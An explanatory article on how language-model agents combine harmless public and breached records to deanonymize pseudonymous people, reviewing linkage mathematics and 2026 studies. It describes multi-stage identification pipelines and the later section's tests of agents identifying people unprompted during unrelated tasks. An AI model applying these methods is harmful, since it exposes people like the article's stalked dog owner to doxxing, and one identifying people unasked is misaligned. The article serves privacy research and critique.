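# How AI agents combine harmless exposed data into profiles of people

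## How harmless records identify people when combined

Aggregation means combining separate records about a person so that together they reveal what none reveals alone. Credit agencies, epidemiologists, detectives and stalkers all do it. Until recently it took patience or training, and the effort involved protected most people. Language models that search the web and run code can now do much of the work.

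### One post, one web page, one old order

Hanna Vesely, an invented person, lives in a city of one million. On a forum for dog owners, she complains under a pseudonym about a local breeder. She mentions that she works nights at an animal hospital, keeps retired greyhounds and walks them along the canal near her home. Her employer's website has a staff page with her full name, her job and a photograph of her with two greyhounds. Nine years ago, thieves copied the customer file of an online pet shop, which includes the name H. Vesely, a street address and an order for two greyhound coats.

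Each of these records reveals little on its own. The post has no name in it, the staff page is meant for clients, and the shop's file lists strangers and what they bought. But a breeder with a grudge who combines them learns the critic's name, her home address and the hours when she is out.

Record linkage is deciding that two records concern the same person, as the breeder did with the staff page and the line in the shop's file. The woman's job, dogs and part of town are quasi-identifiers, details that do not identify a person alone but can in combination. The textbook examples are a birth date and a postcode. Deanonymization is finding the real person behind a pseudonym, as the breeder did with Hanna's post, or behind a record whose publisher has removed the name. The shop's file is now part of a breach corpus, a collection of records stolen or scraped from services and still in circulation.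 Infostealer logs circulate in much the same way, and each holds the passwords, cookies and browsing data that malware has copied from one person's computer.

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is investigators' term for work that uses sources anyone can consult or buy. A lot can be bought, because companies called data brokers collect personal data from many sources and sell it, including people's addresses and information about their relatives.

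If the hospital had not published a staff page, the breeder might have tried enumeration, which means querying a service with every possible value, such as every phone number, to learn which ones exist. Some services have an API, an interface for programs, that lets an app check whether a phone number has an account. A person who submits every number in a region learns which ones have accounts, and sometimes also gets a name or photograph.

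All of this would take an afternoon for someone who knows how, but few dog breeders do. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out its own steps, such as searching, running code and querying databases. If an agent can do this work on request, the breeder with a grudge doesn't need to know how.

### Counting the candidates

The number of clues needed to identify someone depends on the size of the candidate pool, the set of people or accounts the investigator searches for a match. A clue that cuts the pool in half provides one bit of information. Narrowing 8 billion people down to one takes about 33 halvings, or 33 bits, since 2 to the power of 33 is roughly 8.6 billion. In general, a fact that is true of a share *p* of people provides −log2(*p*) bits.

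The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has calculated how much a US ZIP code helps to identify someone. By its figures, 452 people live in ZIP code 40203, part of Louisville, so knowing that someone lives there gives 23.8 bits of identifying information when the pool is the whole planet. A birthday without the year adds 8.5 bits and gender adds 1, for a total of 33.3, which is probably enough to identify the person. Beverly Hills 90210, with 21,733 residents, gives only 18.2 bits. The same type of fact can therefore give quite different amounts of information about different people, and anyone in a thinly populated place starts out easier to identify.

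Hanna's pool is her city. Suppose 1 person in 500 there works in animal care, 1 in 200 keeps greyhounds and 1 in 50 lives near the canal. If these facts are independent of one another, the number of other residents who match all of them by chance is

1,000,000 × 1/500 × 1/200 × 1/50 = 0.2.

None of the three clues about Hanna is remarkable. Two thousand people in the city share her line of work, and twenty thousand live near the canal. But the clues provide 9.0, 7.6 and 5.6 bits of information, or 22.3 together, and identifying one person in a city of a million takes only 19.9. The expected number of other people who match all three clues is 0.2, so there is about an 82% chance that Hanna is the only match.

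Adding up the bits from each clue is only correct if the clues are independent. People who work with animals are more likely than others to take in retired racing dogs. If 1 in 20 of them keeps greyhounds, instead of 1 in 200, the dogs add only 4.3 bits to what the job already revealed, and the expected number of other matches rises from 0.2 to 2. A breeder who then picks a match at random will be wrong more often than right. In an extreme case described by EFF, a star sign provides 3.6 bits on its own but none to someone who already knows the birthday.

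Correlation can also make a person easier to find. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes a Chicago ZIP code that consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. Being under 65 is common, as is living in Chicago, so the rarity of younger people in that ZIP code shows up only when age and location are considered together. Even a shortlist of three greyhound owners offers little protection when the breeder can identify the right one by looking at three photographs.

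### Weighing a match

The clues so far have been either true or false, but two real records of one person often disagree because people marry, move and misspell their addresses. Statisticians met this problem long before the internet, when they tried to join birth, death and hospital files. In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the mathematical model that much record linkage still uses.

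For each field, *m* is the probability that two records agree if they belong to the same person, and *u* is the probability that they agree if they belong to different people. Agreement gives the pair a weight of log2(*m*/*u*) bits, and disagreement gives it a weight of log2((1−*m*)/(1−*u*)), which is normally negative.

Return to the hospital's staff page and the pet shop's file. Say that two records of the same person share a surname 90% of the time, and that 1 person in 20,000 is called Vesely. Then *m*/*u* is 0.9 divided by 0.00005, or 18,000, and the weight is log2(18,000), about 14.1 bits. The other fields work the same way, with invented rates:

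| Agreement on | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Weight (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname Vesely | 0.9 | 0.00005 | 18,000 | 14.1 |
| Greyhounds | 0.6 | 0.002 | 300 | 8.2 |
| Home city | 0.8 | 0.02 | 40 | 5.3 |

For a match to be likely, these weights must outweigh the starting odds. If the shop had a million customers and Hanna was one of them, the odds that any given line is hers are a million to one against, or −19.9 bits. The surname alone leaves the odds at about 56 to 1 against, because some fifty other customers share it. Adding the greyhound coats makes them 5 to 1 in favour, and adding the city makes them 216 to 1 in favour. If her surname had been Smith, shared by 1 person in 100, the same agreements would have left the odds about even.

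Adding the weights assumes independence again, so the warning about animal lovers and greyhounds holds here too.

Fellegi and Sunter also proposed two cut-offs. A program links every pair above the upper one and rejects every pair below the lower one, and a clerk reads the pairs in between. Much of the expense comes from the clerk's work, because the hard cases need someone to notice that "Bill" may be "William" or that a night-shift nurse is unlikely to post from a beach at three in the morning. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models for this kind of reading in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

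### Why large pools produce wrong names

In one experiment, Lermen and colleagues searched a pool of about 89,000 active users of Hacker News, a technology forum. Suppose a matching test wrongly declares two unrelated profiles to be the same person only once in 100,000 comparisons. Searching a pool of this size takes about 89,000 comparisons, so even that test would produce an average of about 0.89 false matches per search.

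Precision is the share of the investigator's identifications that are correct. Recall is the share of the people who could be identified that the investigator correctly identifies. Suppose the investigator runs 1,000 searches, each for someone who is in the pool. The test finds the right account in 900 of them and also returns about 890 wrong accounts. Recall is 90%, but precision is only about 50%, because 900 of the roughly 1,790 identifications are correct.

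The investigator can demand stronger evidence by setting a stricter threshold, which might cut the false-match rate to 1 in 10 million but lose half the true matches. That would leave 450 correct matches and about 9 wrong ones, for a precision of 98% and a recall of 45%. Neither figure means much without the other, since a tool that names only one person a year and gets that person right has perfect precision.

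There is a further trap when the person may not be in the pool at all. Lermen and colleagues write precision as a function of π, the share of targets who have a match to find:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

TPR is recall. FMR is the share of findable targets for whom the tool names the wrong person, and FPIR is the share of unfindable targets for whom it names anyone. With a recall of 45% and a rate of 1% for each type of error, precision is 98% when every target is findable but 31% when only 1 in 100 is, even though the tool hasn't changed. Hanna's breeder doesn't know whether the critic's name is anywhere on the web, and the precision of the breeder's search may well be closer to 31%. At that level, most of the people the tool names had nothing to do with the forum post, but a breeder with a grudge may still turn up at their doors.

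People are harder to single out in larger datasets, but the protection is limited. In *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (2018), five randomly chosen apps on a person's phone were enough to single that person out 45.89% of the time among 1 million people and 32.09% of the time among 3.5 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, used three months of location data and found that the risk fell only slowly as the dataset grew. They were testing some scholars' argument that high re-identification rates occur only in small datasets.

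Extrapolating from small tests is still risky. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, built a model with two adjustable parameters that forecasts accuracy in a large population from accuracy in a small one. It fitted 476 measured curves closely and did much better than rules of thumb based on entropy, which count bits. The 33-bit arithmetic helps explain why identification is possible, but it is a crude way to predict how often a given technique will work on a whole country. Rocher and colleagues offer their model partly as a way to expose identification systems that do well in the laboratory but fail at scale.

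### Identification before language models

Researchers and journalists had shown by hand, or with ordinary statistics, that names are easy to recover from supposedly anonymous data. Sweeney's case is the best known. American states were sharing copies of hospital records that left out patients' names but often included their postcode, birth date and gender. Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave the same details alongside each voter's name and address, so anyone with both lists could match them and attach names to diagnoses. Sweeney found the hospital record of the state's governor, William Weld, this way.

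The join works because there are far more combinations of ZIP code, gender and birth date than people. Cambridge had 5 ZIP codes, 2 recorded genders and about 36,500 possible birth dates, which makes about 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters. Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that 87% of the US population, 216 million people out of 248 million, were likely to be unique by five-digit ZIP code, gender and full date of birth. The share was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

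Sweeney's figure of 87% is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not be sure why the results differed, because he lacked the details of Sweeney's method, but he suspected the 1990 data, since the census tables by ZIP code grouped ages into five-year bands. At county level the results are fairly close, with 14.8% for Golle and 18% for Sweeney. Golle also found that far fewer people can be identified from less detailed data. ZIP code, gender and year of birth, without the full date, single out only 0.2% of Americans.

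Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, estimates that ZIP code, sex and birth date together carry 29.7 bits of information. The US population is between 2²⁸ and 2²⁹, so this is, on average, just enough to identify everyone. But people are spread unevenly across ZIP codes and ages, so the combination identifies residents of small ZIP codes more readily than those of crowded ones. People who aren't unique can still be narrowed down to a small group. Golle found that 43.6% of people belong to a group of five or fewer who share the same county, gender and full birth date.

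Behaviour identifies people even better than demographics. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people in a small European country. Four points, each an approximate place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of them. The share varies with the data, and *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* put it at nearly 75% for phone records from Shenzhen. To name someone in the records, somebody has to know four places where that person was, and when, from a source that includes the name. Social media posts and conference programmes supply this information, but not for everybody.

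Search queries often contain such clues. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs for research, with a number in place of each user's name. The logs held about 20 million queries from around 650,000 users, according to *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026). Two *New York Times* reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, picked out user 4417749, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision of the same county, and for several people with the surname Arnold. They traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who recognised them as her own. Zeller told Battelle (2006), who wrote a blog about the search industry, that they had found her easily. Her log also included searches about her friends' illnesses, which she often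 looked up for them.

The film-rental company Netflix had published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008), Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov asked how much a person would need to know about a subscriber's taste in films to find that subscriber's record. They wrote an algorithm to do this, whereas the reporters had chosen a promising log and read it.

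1. The investigator writes down a few films the target has seen, with approximate ratings and dates. Some may be wrong.
2. For each subscriber in the dataset, the program compares the ratings and dates for those films. The closer they are, the more points the subscriber gets. The credit fades on a scale of 1.5 stars for ratings and 30 days for dates.
3. The program multiplies the points for each film by a weight, 1/log(*n*), where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated it. A film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as a film with 100,000.
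4. It adds up the points and ranks all the subscribers.
5. It takes the gap between the best score and the runner-up and divides it by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result is no more than 1.5, it reports no match.

Step 3 applies the intuition from the Vesely and Smith example, that sharing something rare is better evidence than sharing something common. (The Netflix weighting favours rarity less strongly than a Fellegi–Sunter weight, which would favour the obscure film by a factor of about five.) Large pools produce false matches, so step 5 requires the best record to score clearly above all the others, not just to score highly. That mattered here because Netflix had released records for less than an eighth of its subscribers, so the target's record was quite likely to be missing. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted a target's record and ran the search again, the algorithm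 usually reported no match.

Eight film ratings with their dates were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. Without dates, eight ratings of films outside the 500 most popular were enough for 84%, even if two of them were wrong.

Those percentages come from a simulation. Narayanan and Shmatikov drew the clues from the Netflix records themselves and added errors, so the percentages measure how distinctive the records are to someone who already has the clues. They also tested real people, but only a few dozen users of IMDb, a website where people rate films in public, because its terms of service restricted bulk copying. Two of the users matched Netflix records, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations, while for nearly all the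 others the gap was 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the two matches, though gaps that large are hard to explain by chance. From one of the matched records, Narayanan and Shmatikov inferred the man's politics, based on his opinions of two political documentaries, and guessed at his religion. He had rated none of those films in public.

Researchers have since rerun both the Netflix and the AOL cases with agents.

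### Practical obscurity as a matter of price

If all this was possible by 2008, it needs explaining why most pseudonymous accounts stayed pseudonymous. Sweeney needed a matching list with names on it, Narayanan and Shmatikov needed data already laid out in rows and columns, and the *Times* needed reporters with time to read. Forum posts are none of these things. Lermen and colleagues call the result practical obscurity, the protection a person has because public facts about them are laborious to find and combine. (The phrase has a legal history, in US disputes over access to criminal records.)

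Let *V* be what the identification is worth to the investigator, *p* the chance of success and *C* the cost of trying. An investigation makes sense when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *V* is greater than *C*/*p*.

Suppose the breeder would pay €60 to learn who wrote the post. A private investigator charges €400 and succeeds half the time, so hiring one is worthwhile only for someone who values the answer at more than €800, and the breeder drops the matter. Now an agent offers to try for €5 and succeeds one time in three. The threshold falls to €15, so trying to identify Hanna becomes worthwhile for the breeder, even though she has posted nothing new and the agent succeeds less often than the investigator. Lermen and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments, in which the models used signals that a skilled human would also have recognised but changed the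 cost of doing so.

Obscurity does little to protect people whom someone badly wants to find, however much time or money the search takes. A violent former partner may spend months searching, and a government can pay a team. Faster, cheaper searches mostly affect the much larger number of people in whom nobody has more than a passing interest, such as the author of a bad review or one of a hundred thousand possible targets for a fraudster who expects to make a few euros from each. A fraudster making so little per victim could never justify hiring a private investigator for each one.

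D'Entremont and colleagues express re-identification risk in the standard way, as the probability that someone attempts an attack multiplied by the probability that the attack succeeds. Stripping names and blurring dates lowers the second probability. Practical obscurity, the difficulty of finding and combining scattered records, mostly lowered the first, without anyone having to maintain it. If attacks have since become easier, an assessment that bases the first probability on past experience will underestimate the risk.

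D'Entremont and colleagues also measured the cost of the modern equivalent of the AOL search. European Union law requires Google to share anonymised search data with competitors, and the team tested a sample of it by acting as a determined intruder. They picked 98,501 people who had taken part in events such as conferences and races, built profiles of them from public sources and tried to find their searches. Google's staff checked the suspected matches. The team identified 0.094% of these people, fewer than 1 in 1,000. Each confirmed match took an average of three hours and €105, excluding the cost of the AI model they used and Google's time for checking.

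D'Entremont and colleagues judge the overall risk insignificant because the rate is below the 0.47% limit they had set beforehand, but they also judge €105 too little to deter anyone. That €105 buys a match with whoever happens to be findable. At this rate, an intruder who wanted one particular person's searches would fail more than 999 times in 1,000, whatever the budget per attempt. The same dataset can therefore be cheap to exploit for a blackmailer who will take any victim and nearly useless to Hanna's breeder, who wants only her.

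## Tests of matching pseudonymous accounts to people

When d'Entremont and colleagues thought they had found someone's searches, Google's staff could tell them whether they were right. Only the owner of a pseudonymous forum account can confirm a match, and a researcher who writes to ask has already identified the owner, which is what the owner feared. Lermen and colleagues, who published their tests of language models in February 2026, therefore began by collecting accounts whose owners' identities they already knew.

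### Accounts with known owners

Lermen and colleagues tested whether a model could match Hacker News accounts to their owners' LinkedIn profiles. They collected accounts that linked to LinkedIn, then had a language model delete that link and anything else that would lead straight to the owner in a web search, such as a personal website or a username on another service. The language model also replaced unusual project names with generic descriptions. It kept employers, universities, hobbies and even colleagues' names, because a search for any of these would turn up many people or someone else.

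The other method does not require users who have published their names. Lermen and colleagues made two sets of posts from a single user of Reddit, a discussion site divided into thousands of communities, as if two accounts had written them. They knew that the two sets belonged together, and they could repeat this for thousands of users without learning who any of them were.

### An agent on the open web

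In the simplest test, a model summarised each user's posts, and an agent with web search tried to identify the user from the summary, which contained no names or usernames. Lermen and colleagues did not publish the agent, its instructions or its tools. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

The agent correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 users and gave no name for the other 87, so 90% of the names it gave were correct.

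The agent did less well on Reddit. One group was 25 academics whose usernames gave away their real names, which the team then removed. The agent got 13 right and 5 wrong, for a recall of 52% and a precision of 72%. The other group was 36 people who had posted their own LinkedIn address to get advice on their CVs. The agent got 9 right and 1 wrong, and gave no name for the other 26. Lermen and colleagues suspect that these people were harder to find because they mostly discussed software jobs in general terms, without naming employers or projects. Both groups are too small for precise estimates. A score of 9 out of 10, for example, is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

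The Hacker News result may also overstate the agent's ability. The team removed the LinkedIn links from the summaries, but the original profiles were still public, so the agent could have found them while searching the web. A truly pseudonymous account has no such page to find.

### The redacted interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, 125 of them with scientists. An AI system conducted the interviews, and Anthropic removed some identifying details before publication. Nobody has published a list of the interviewees, which makes the transcripts a more realistic target than a doctored Hacker News profile but also means that people outside Anthropic can't check whether a match is correct.

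Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 scientists' transcripts to specific publications. Lermen and colleagues then ran their own agent on transcripts from 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and it named 11 people. The team compared each transcript with the named person's academic profile, found contradictions in two cases and counted the other nine as correct.

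That count is a judgement, because no interviewee has confirmed a match. A reader can spot a contradiction, but may not be able to tell the interviewee from a colleague who worked on the same project in the same laboratory. The nine people are 27% of the 33 whom the agent tried to identify, and 7% of the 125 scientists in the dataset.

Two later papers covered all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) found verifiable evidence of who the speaker was for 53 of them, including cases where the evidence pointed to a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) applied a stricter rule and counted 43, or 3.4% of the interviews.

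Wen and Li's first pass produced 124 transcripts with a high-confidence candidate. In 60 of these the agent had only found Anthropic's dataset, and in 3 it had found a business. In the other 61 it had named a person, and a second try at the 60 produced 11 more names. Wen and Li then ran the agent up to four times on each of these 72 transcripts and kept a match only if the same name came up at least three times. Forty-two matches passed, and a less direct method added one. About four in ten of the names failed when the same kind of agent tried again. Even the matches that passed could be wrong, because an agent can make the same mistake three times.

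The interviewees were also not exactly hiding their identities. Anthropic told Li that they had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

### From a pile of posts to a name

An agent on the open web gives one result per person, and it is hard to know how much the search engine contributed to it. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a pipeline that searches a fixed pool of accounts in four stages, called extract, search, reason and calibrate. In its main test, the pipeline starts with a known person and looks for that person's pseudonymous account.

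Suppose the manager of the animal hospital wants to know what Hanna Vesely writes online. The manager has Hanna's professional profile, which lists a nursing diploma from a college on the coast and nine years on the night team. The manager also has a copy of the dog forum, which has 50,000 accounts. One of them is Hanna's, with several hundred posts.

In the extraction step, a language model reads each account's posts and writes a short description. It reduces Hanna's years of advice about feeding and racing injuries to a few lines: she works nights with animals, keeps two retired greyhounds, lives near a canal, grew up by the sea, and sings in a choir.

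In the search stage, a second model converts every description into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a computer can compare two lists almost instantly. The program compares the embedding of Hanna's professional profile with all 50,000 others and keeps the closest 100. Her account ranks fourteenth, and the account of a vet in the same city who writes about work all the time ranks first.

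In the **Reason** step, a cheap language model reads the 100 descriptions and picks the best candidate, or none. It rejects the vet, who mentions performing surgery, and chooses number fourteen. A more capable, expensive model then examines that pair. A childhood by the sea is consistent with a college on the coast, the night shifts match, and nothing contradicts the pairing.

In the calibration step, the second model also gives a confidence score, say 0.93 out of 1. The tool names Hanna's account if the manager accepts anything above 0.9, but names nobody if the manager requires 0.95. Lermen and colleagues knew the correct matches, so they could move this threshold to measure recall at any level of precision they chose. The manager doesn't know the correct matches and has to guess how likely a match scored 0.93 is to be right.

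### Searching 89,000 accounts

For the main test, Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had Hacker News accounts and searched for those accounts among about 89,000. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method, reducing each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, employers and cities. The table shows the share of the 987 people whom each method found at three levels of precision.

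| Method | Recall at 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

Embedding search often puts the right account near the top, but its similarity scores are a poor guide to whether the top account is the right one. Embeddings alone are usable if one wrong name in ten is acceptable, but almost useless if the limit is one in a hundred. Having a model read the shortlist fixes most of this problem. When that model was set to reason less, recall at 90% precision hardly changed, but recall at 99% precision fell from 45.1% to 36.0%, apparently because the additional reasoning helps distinguish the right account from similar ones.

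The 45.1% figure corresponds to 445 correct matches and about 4 wrong ones, so one or two more errors near the threshold could change it substantially. Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% for the same pool at the same precision in a separate analysis of pool sizes, so a fair reading is "between a third and a half".

The 0.1% also needs careful interpretation, because the Netflix method was built for ratings with dates, and a checklist of skills and employers is a poor substitute. Even with no precision requirement, the method ranked the right account first for only 5.1% of people. This is fair evidence that it works poorly on CVs and forum posts, but it doesn't show that only a language model could do better. Lermen and colleagues did not test methods that compare writing style.

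### One shared film or ten

A second test used data closer to the kind the old method was made for. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who in 2024 had posted both in the site's main film community and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as those for horror or film recommendations. They treated each user's posts in the main community as one account and their posts in the smaller ones as another. A language model turned the posts into lists of films with estimated ratings and dates, and both methods worked only from these lists.

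Even so, the Netflix method found nobody at 99% precision, and the new pipeline found 2.8%. At 90% precision it found 8.5%. Nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both places, and the number of shared films made a large difference:

| Films mentioned in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
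| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

The matches in the four groups add up to the overall total, which suggests that a single confidence threshold applied to everyone. If so, the 90% is an average, and matches based on one film were probably wrong more than 10% of the time.

These numbers are low because taste in films was the only clue. They are useful mainly for the slope. Someone who keeps two accounts and mentions the odd film on both is hard to link this way, but a habit of reviewing everything on both is close to a signature. (Lermen and colleagues dropped users who had no film in common, whom no method of this type could link, so the true average for people with two film accounts would be lower still.)

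### Histories with a year cut out

The third test used everything people wrote. Lermen and colleagues chose Reddit users with at least three years of activity and split each user's history in two. They removed a year of comments around the split so that the halves could not be matched through the same news story or house move. Each half still had at least 100 comments. The pipeline then had to link 5,000 earlier halves to their later halves in a pool of 10,000, 5,000 of them decoys.

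The Netflix method, which in this test compared the communities people had posted in, found 0.4% of the matches at 90% precision. Embedding search found 38.3%, and using a model to select from the 15 closest candidates raised that to 47.8%.

The largest gain came from calibrating by comparison, with a model judging which of two proposed matches was more plausible. The program ranked all the proposed matches by plausibility after 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons, pairing winners with winners as in a chess tournament. Recall rose to 67.3% at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99%.

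A tournament needs many entrants, so it suits someone who wants to link every account on a forum but is useless to a breeder trying to identify one critic. It also doesn't always improve results. On the film data, its recall at 90% precision was less than half that of ordinary confidence scores, perhaps because a weaker model did the judging.

### Measured and projected pools

Reddit and LinkedIn have far more than 89,000 users. To estimate what would happen in larger pools, Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with pools of different sizes and drew a line through the results. These are the figures for 90% precision:

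| Accounts in the pool | Search and reasoning | Embedding search alone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% | Measured |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% | Measured |
| 1 million | 45.1% | 12.1% | Projected |
| 100 million | 27.4% | 0% | Projected |

The line for search and reasoning is

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log10(*N*),

where *N* is the number of accounts. Every tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine percentage points. The line passes within four points of every measurement, so a projection to 1 million, about eleven times the largest pool tested, is a modest step. The projection to 100 million goes more than a thousand times beyond the data, and there is no theory behind the line to say that it stays straight. A similar projection from the split histories gives about 35% at 1 million accounts. Lermen and colleagues call that one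 coarse and ask readers to allow large margins of error, and the same advice applies to the figure for 100 million.

Lermen and colleagues used models from late 2025, so their recall figures are probably too low for what the same pipeline could do with current models. Wen and Li gave several models the same 143 test interviews. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, identified 42.0% of the speakers with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI released in July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting. The sample contained only people whom at least one model had already found, so neither percentage is a rate for the public.

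### Would it work on people who are hiding?

None of the people in these tests had tried hard to stay anonymous. People who link to a CV in their profile have little reason to hide their employer, and removing the link doesn't make their posts any less open. Tests that split one account's history in two have a different bias, because both halves reflect the same interests and the same idea of what is safe to say. Someone who opens a second account to discuss an illness or a bad boss may keep those subjects strictly separate from what they post on the first.

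Lermen and colleagues posted a summary of the paper online, and a reader raised the first of these objections in a comment. The reply was that the redacted interviews came closest to a proper test. They do, but the people interviewed were scientists describing their own published research, which makes them very easy to find by searching.

Lermen and colleagues accept that the recall they measured may overstate recall for ordinary pseudonymous users. But they see no reason why a well-calibrated tool should guess wrongly more often about an average person than about their test subjects. They conclude that when the tool names someone, the name is likely to be right in any setting.

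The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the premise is true. The Hacker News agent named 25 wrong people in 338 attempts. If it made as many mistakes on 338 careful users but correctly identified only 25 of them, instead of 226, half the names it gave would be wrong. A strict threshold reduces this problem. With 4 errors in 987 searches, precision would still be about 92% if recall fell to a tenth of its measured value. This is a good argument for concentrating on strict thresholds, as the paper does.

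Wen and Li wrote 822 synthetic interviews, each based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name. They then used 15 combinations of models and settings to try to identify the people behind the interviews. They blocked search results from the Reddit community where these people had introduced themselves. Because Wen and Li knew who each interview was based on, they could count the mistakes.

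Among the names that models gave with high confidence, 90% were right for professors and 48% for actors. Wen and Li attribute the difference to the public record. A professor's university, field and publications together identify one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast. On average, the models identified 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors. By these figures, the models gave about 6 wrong names per 100 interviews with professors and between 6 and 7 per 100 with actors.

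The premise holds up surprisingly well here, since the rate of wrong guesses was almost the same for two very different groups. But about half the names given for the actors were wrong, because there were so few correct identifications. People who hide successfully are also rarely identified correctly, so someone who runs such a tool on them should expect a much larger share of wrong names than the 10% or 1% in the tables above.

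Whether a tool is "well-calibrated" also depends on the model and its access to web search. For six of Wen and Li's combinations, names marked "high" or "very high" confidence were right at least 89% of the time. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, names marked "very high" were right 97% of the time, but those marked "high" were right only 44% of the time. When Wen and Li took web search away from a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the share of its "very high" answers that were right dropped from 99% to 55%. An investigator would have to calibrate each tool on people whose identities are known, most of whom weren't hiding.

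To simulate people lying, Wen and Li replaced identifying details in the 143 interviews with plausible false ones. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 34.2%, so the false details protected many people. The protection was limited partly because some altered interviews still contained true versions of the same facts elsewhere. Several models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcript errors and still chose the right person.

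### When there is nobody to find

The most serious gap concerns people who have no match in the pool, since everyone in the LinkedIn and film tests had one. A correct match usually ranks above the wrong ones, so its absence makes a false match with a convincing stranger more likely.

Lermen and colleagues also tested targets with no match, by adding 5,000 people to the split histories whose other half was missing. They report that even if only 1 target in 10,000 had a match, the pipeline without its tournament would find at least 9% of those who did, at 90% precision. They call the trend surprising, and the arithmetic is a reason to treat it with caution.

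If 100 of a million searches have a match to find, a recall of 9% yields 9 correct matches, and 90% precision allows only one wrong match. But the experiment included only about 5,000 people without a match, so a single false alarm among them would have implied a rate of about 200 per million. The 9% result can therefore only come from a threshold at which the researchers saw no false alarms. Seeing none in 5,000 people is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 600 per million, at which precision would be about 1.5%.

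The true figure could be anywhere between those extremes, and 5,000 people are too few to narrow it down. The experiment does show that the tool can avoid proposing matches for nearly everyone who has none while still finding some of the people who do have one. That may be enough for someone searching for a few hundred likely targets, but it is much less reassuring for someone searching a whole population in which almost nobody can be found.

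### Memory and missing pages

Models may also recognise some people from their training data. Lermen and colleagues think their models had probably seen Hacker News and Reddit, but probably not LinkedIn. They point out that more reasoning improved the results, which memory alone would not explain. Their argument is reasonable, but how much memory contributed is still unclear.

Three models that anyone can download identified between 15% and 28% of Wen and Li's subjects without searching the web. Many of the subjects were journalists, filmmakers and company founders, so the models' training data is more likely to include information about them than about people in less public jobs, such as nurses.

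For people whom a model doesn't remember, identification depends mostly on the search results. When the right name appeared anywhere in the results, the models identified the person 91% of the time, but even the best combination got the name into the results for only 53% of the interviews. To identify Hanna, the agent would have to find the hospital's staff page. If the hospital took the page down and nothing else online connected her name with greyhounds and night shifts, the breeder's agent would probably return no name or the wrong one.

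## Tests of whether agents identify people without being asked

In the experiments described so far, someone always asked the model to find a person. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent might identify someone without being asked, as a by-product of another task, such as answering an office worker's question about sales from two files.

Researchers first asked agents to repeat the identifications of people from Netflix and AOL data, to see whether the agents could match records without a method designed for the task.

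### The Netflix ratings again

Ko and colleagues drew three random samples of 1,000 subscribers from the Netflix data. They took two, four, six or eight of each target's ratings, changed about half of them by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. The agent received this altered list and the 1,000 anonymous records, and had to pick the record the list came from. It could write and run code but not search the web, and its only guidance was a plain-language instruction to compare films, ratings, dates and overall patterns.

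The team also ran Narayanan and Shmatikov's method on the same data, allowing dates to differ by 14 or 21 days. The table shows the share of targets each method matched correctly. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 are 2025 models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Ratings known | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
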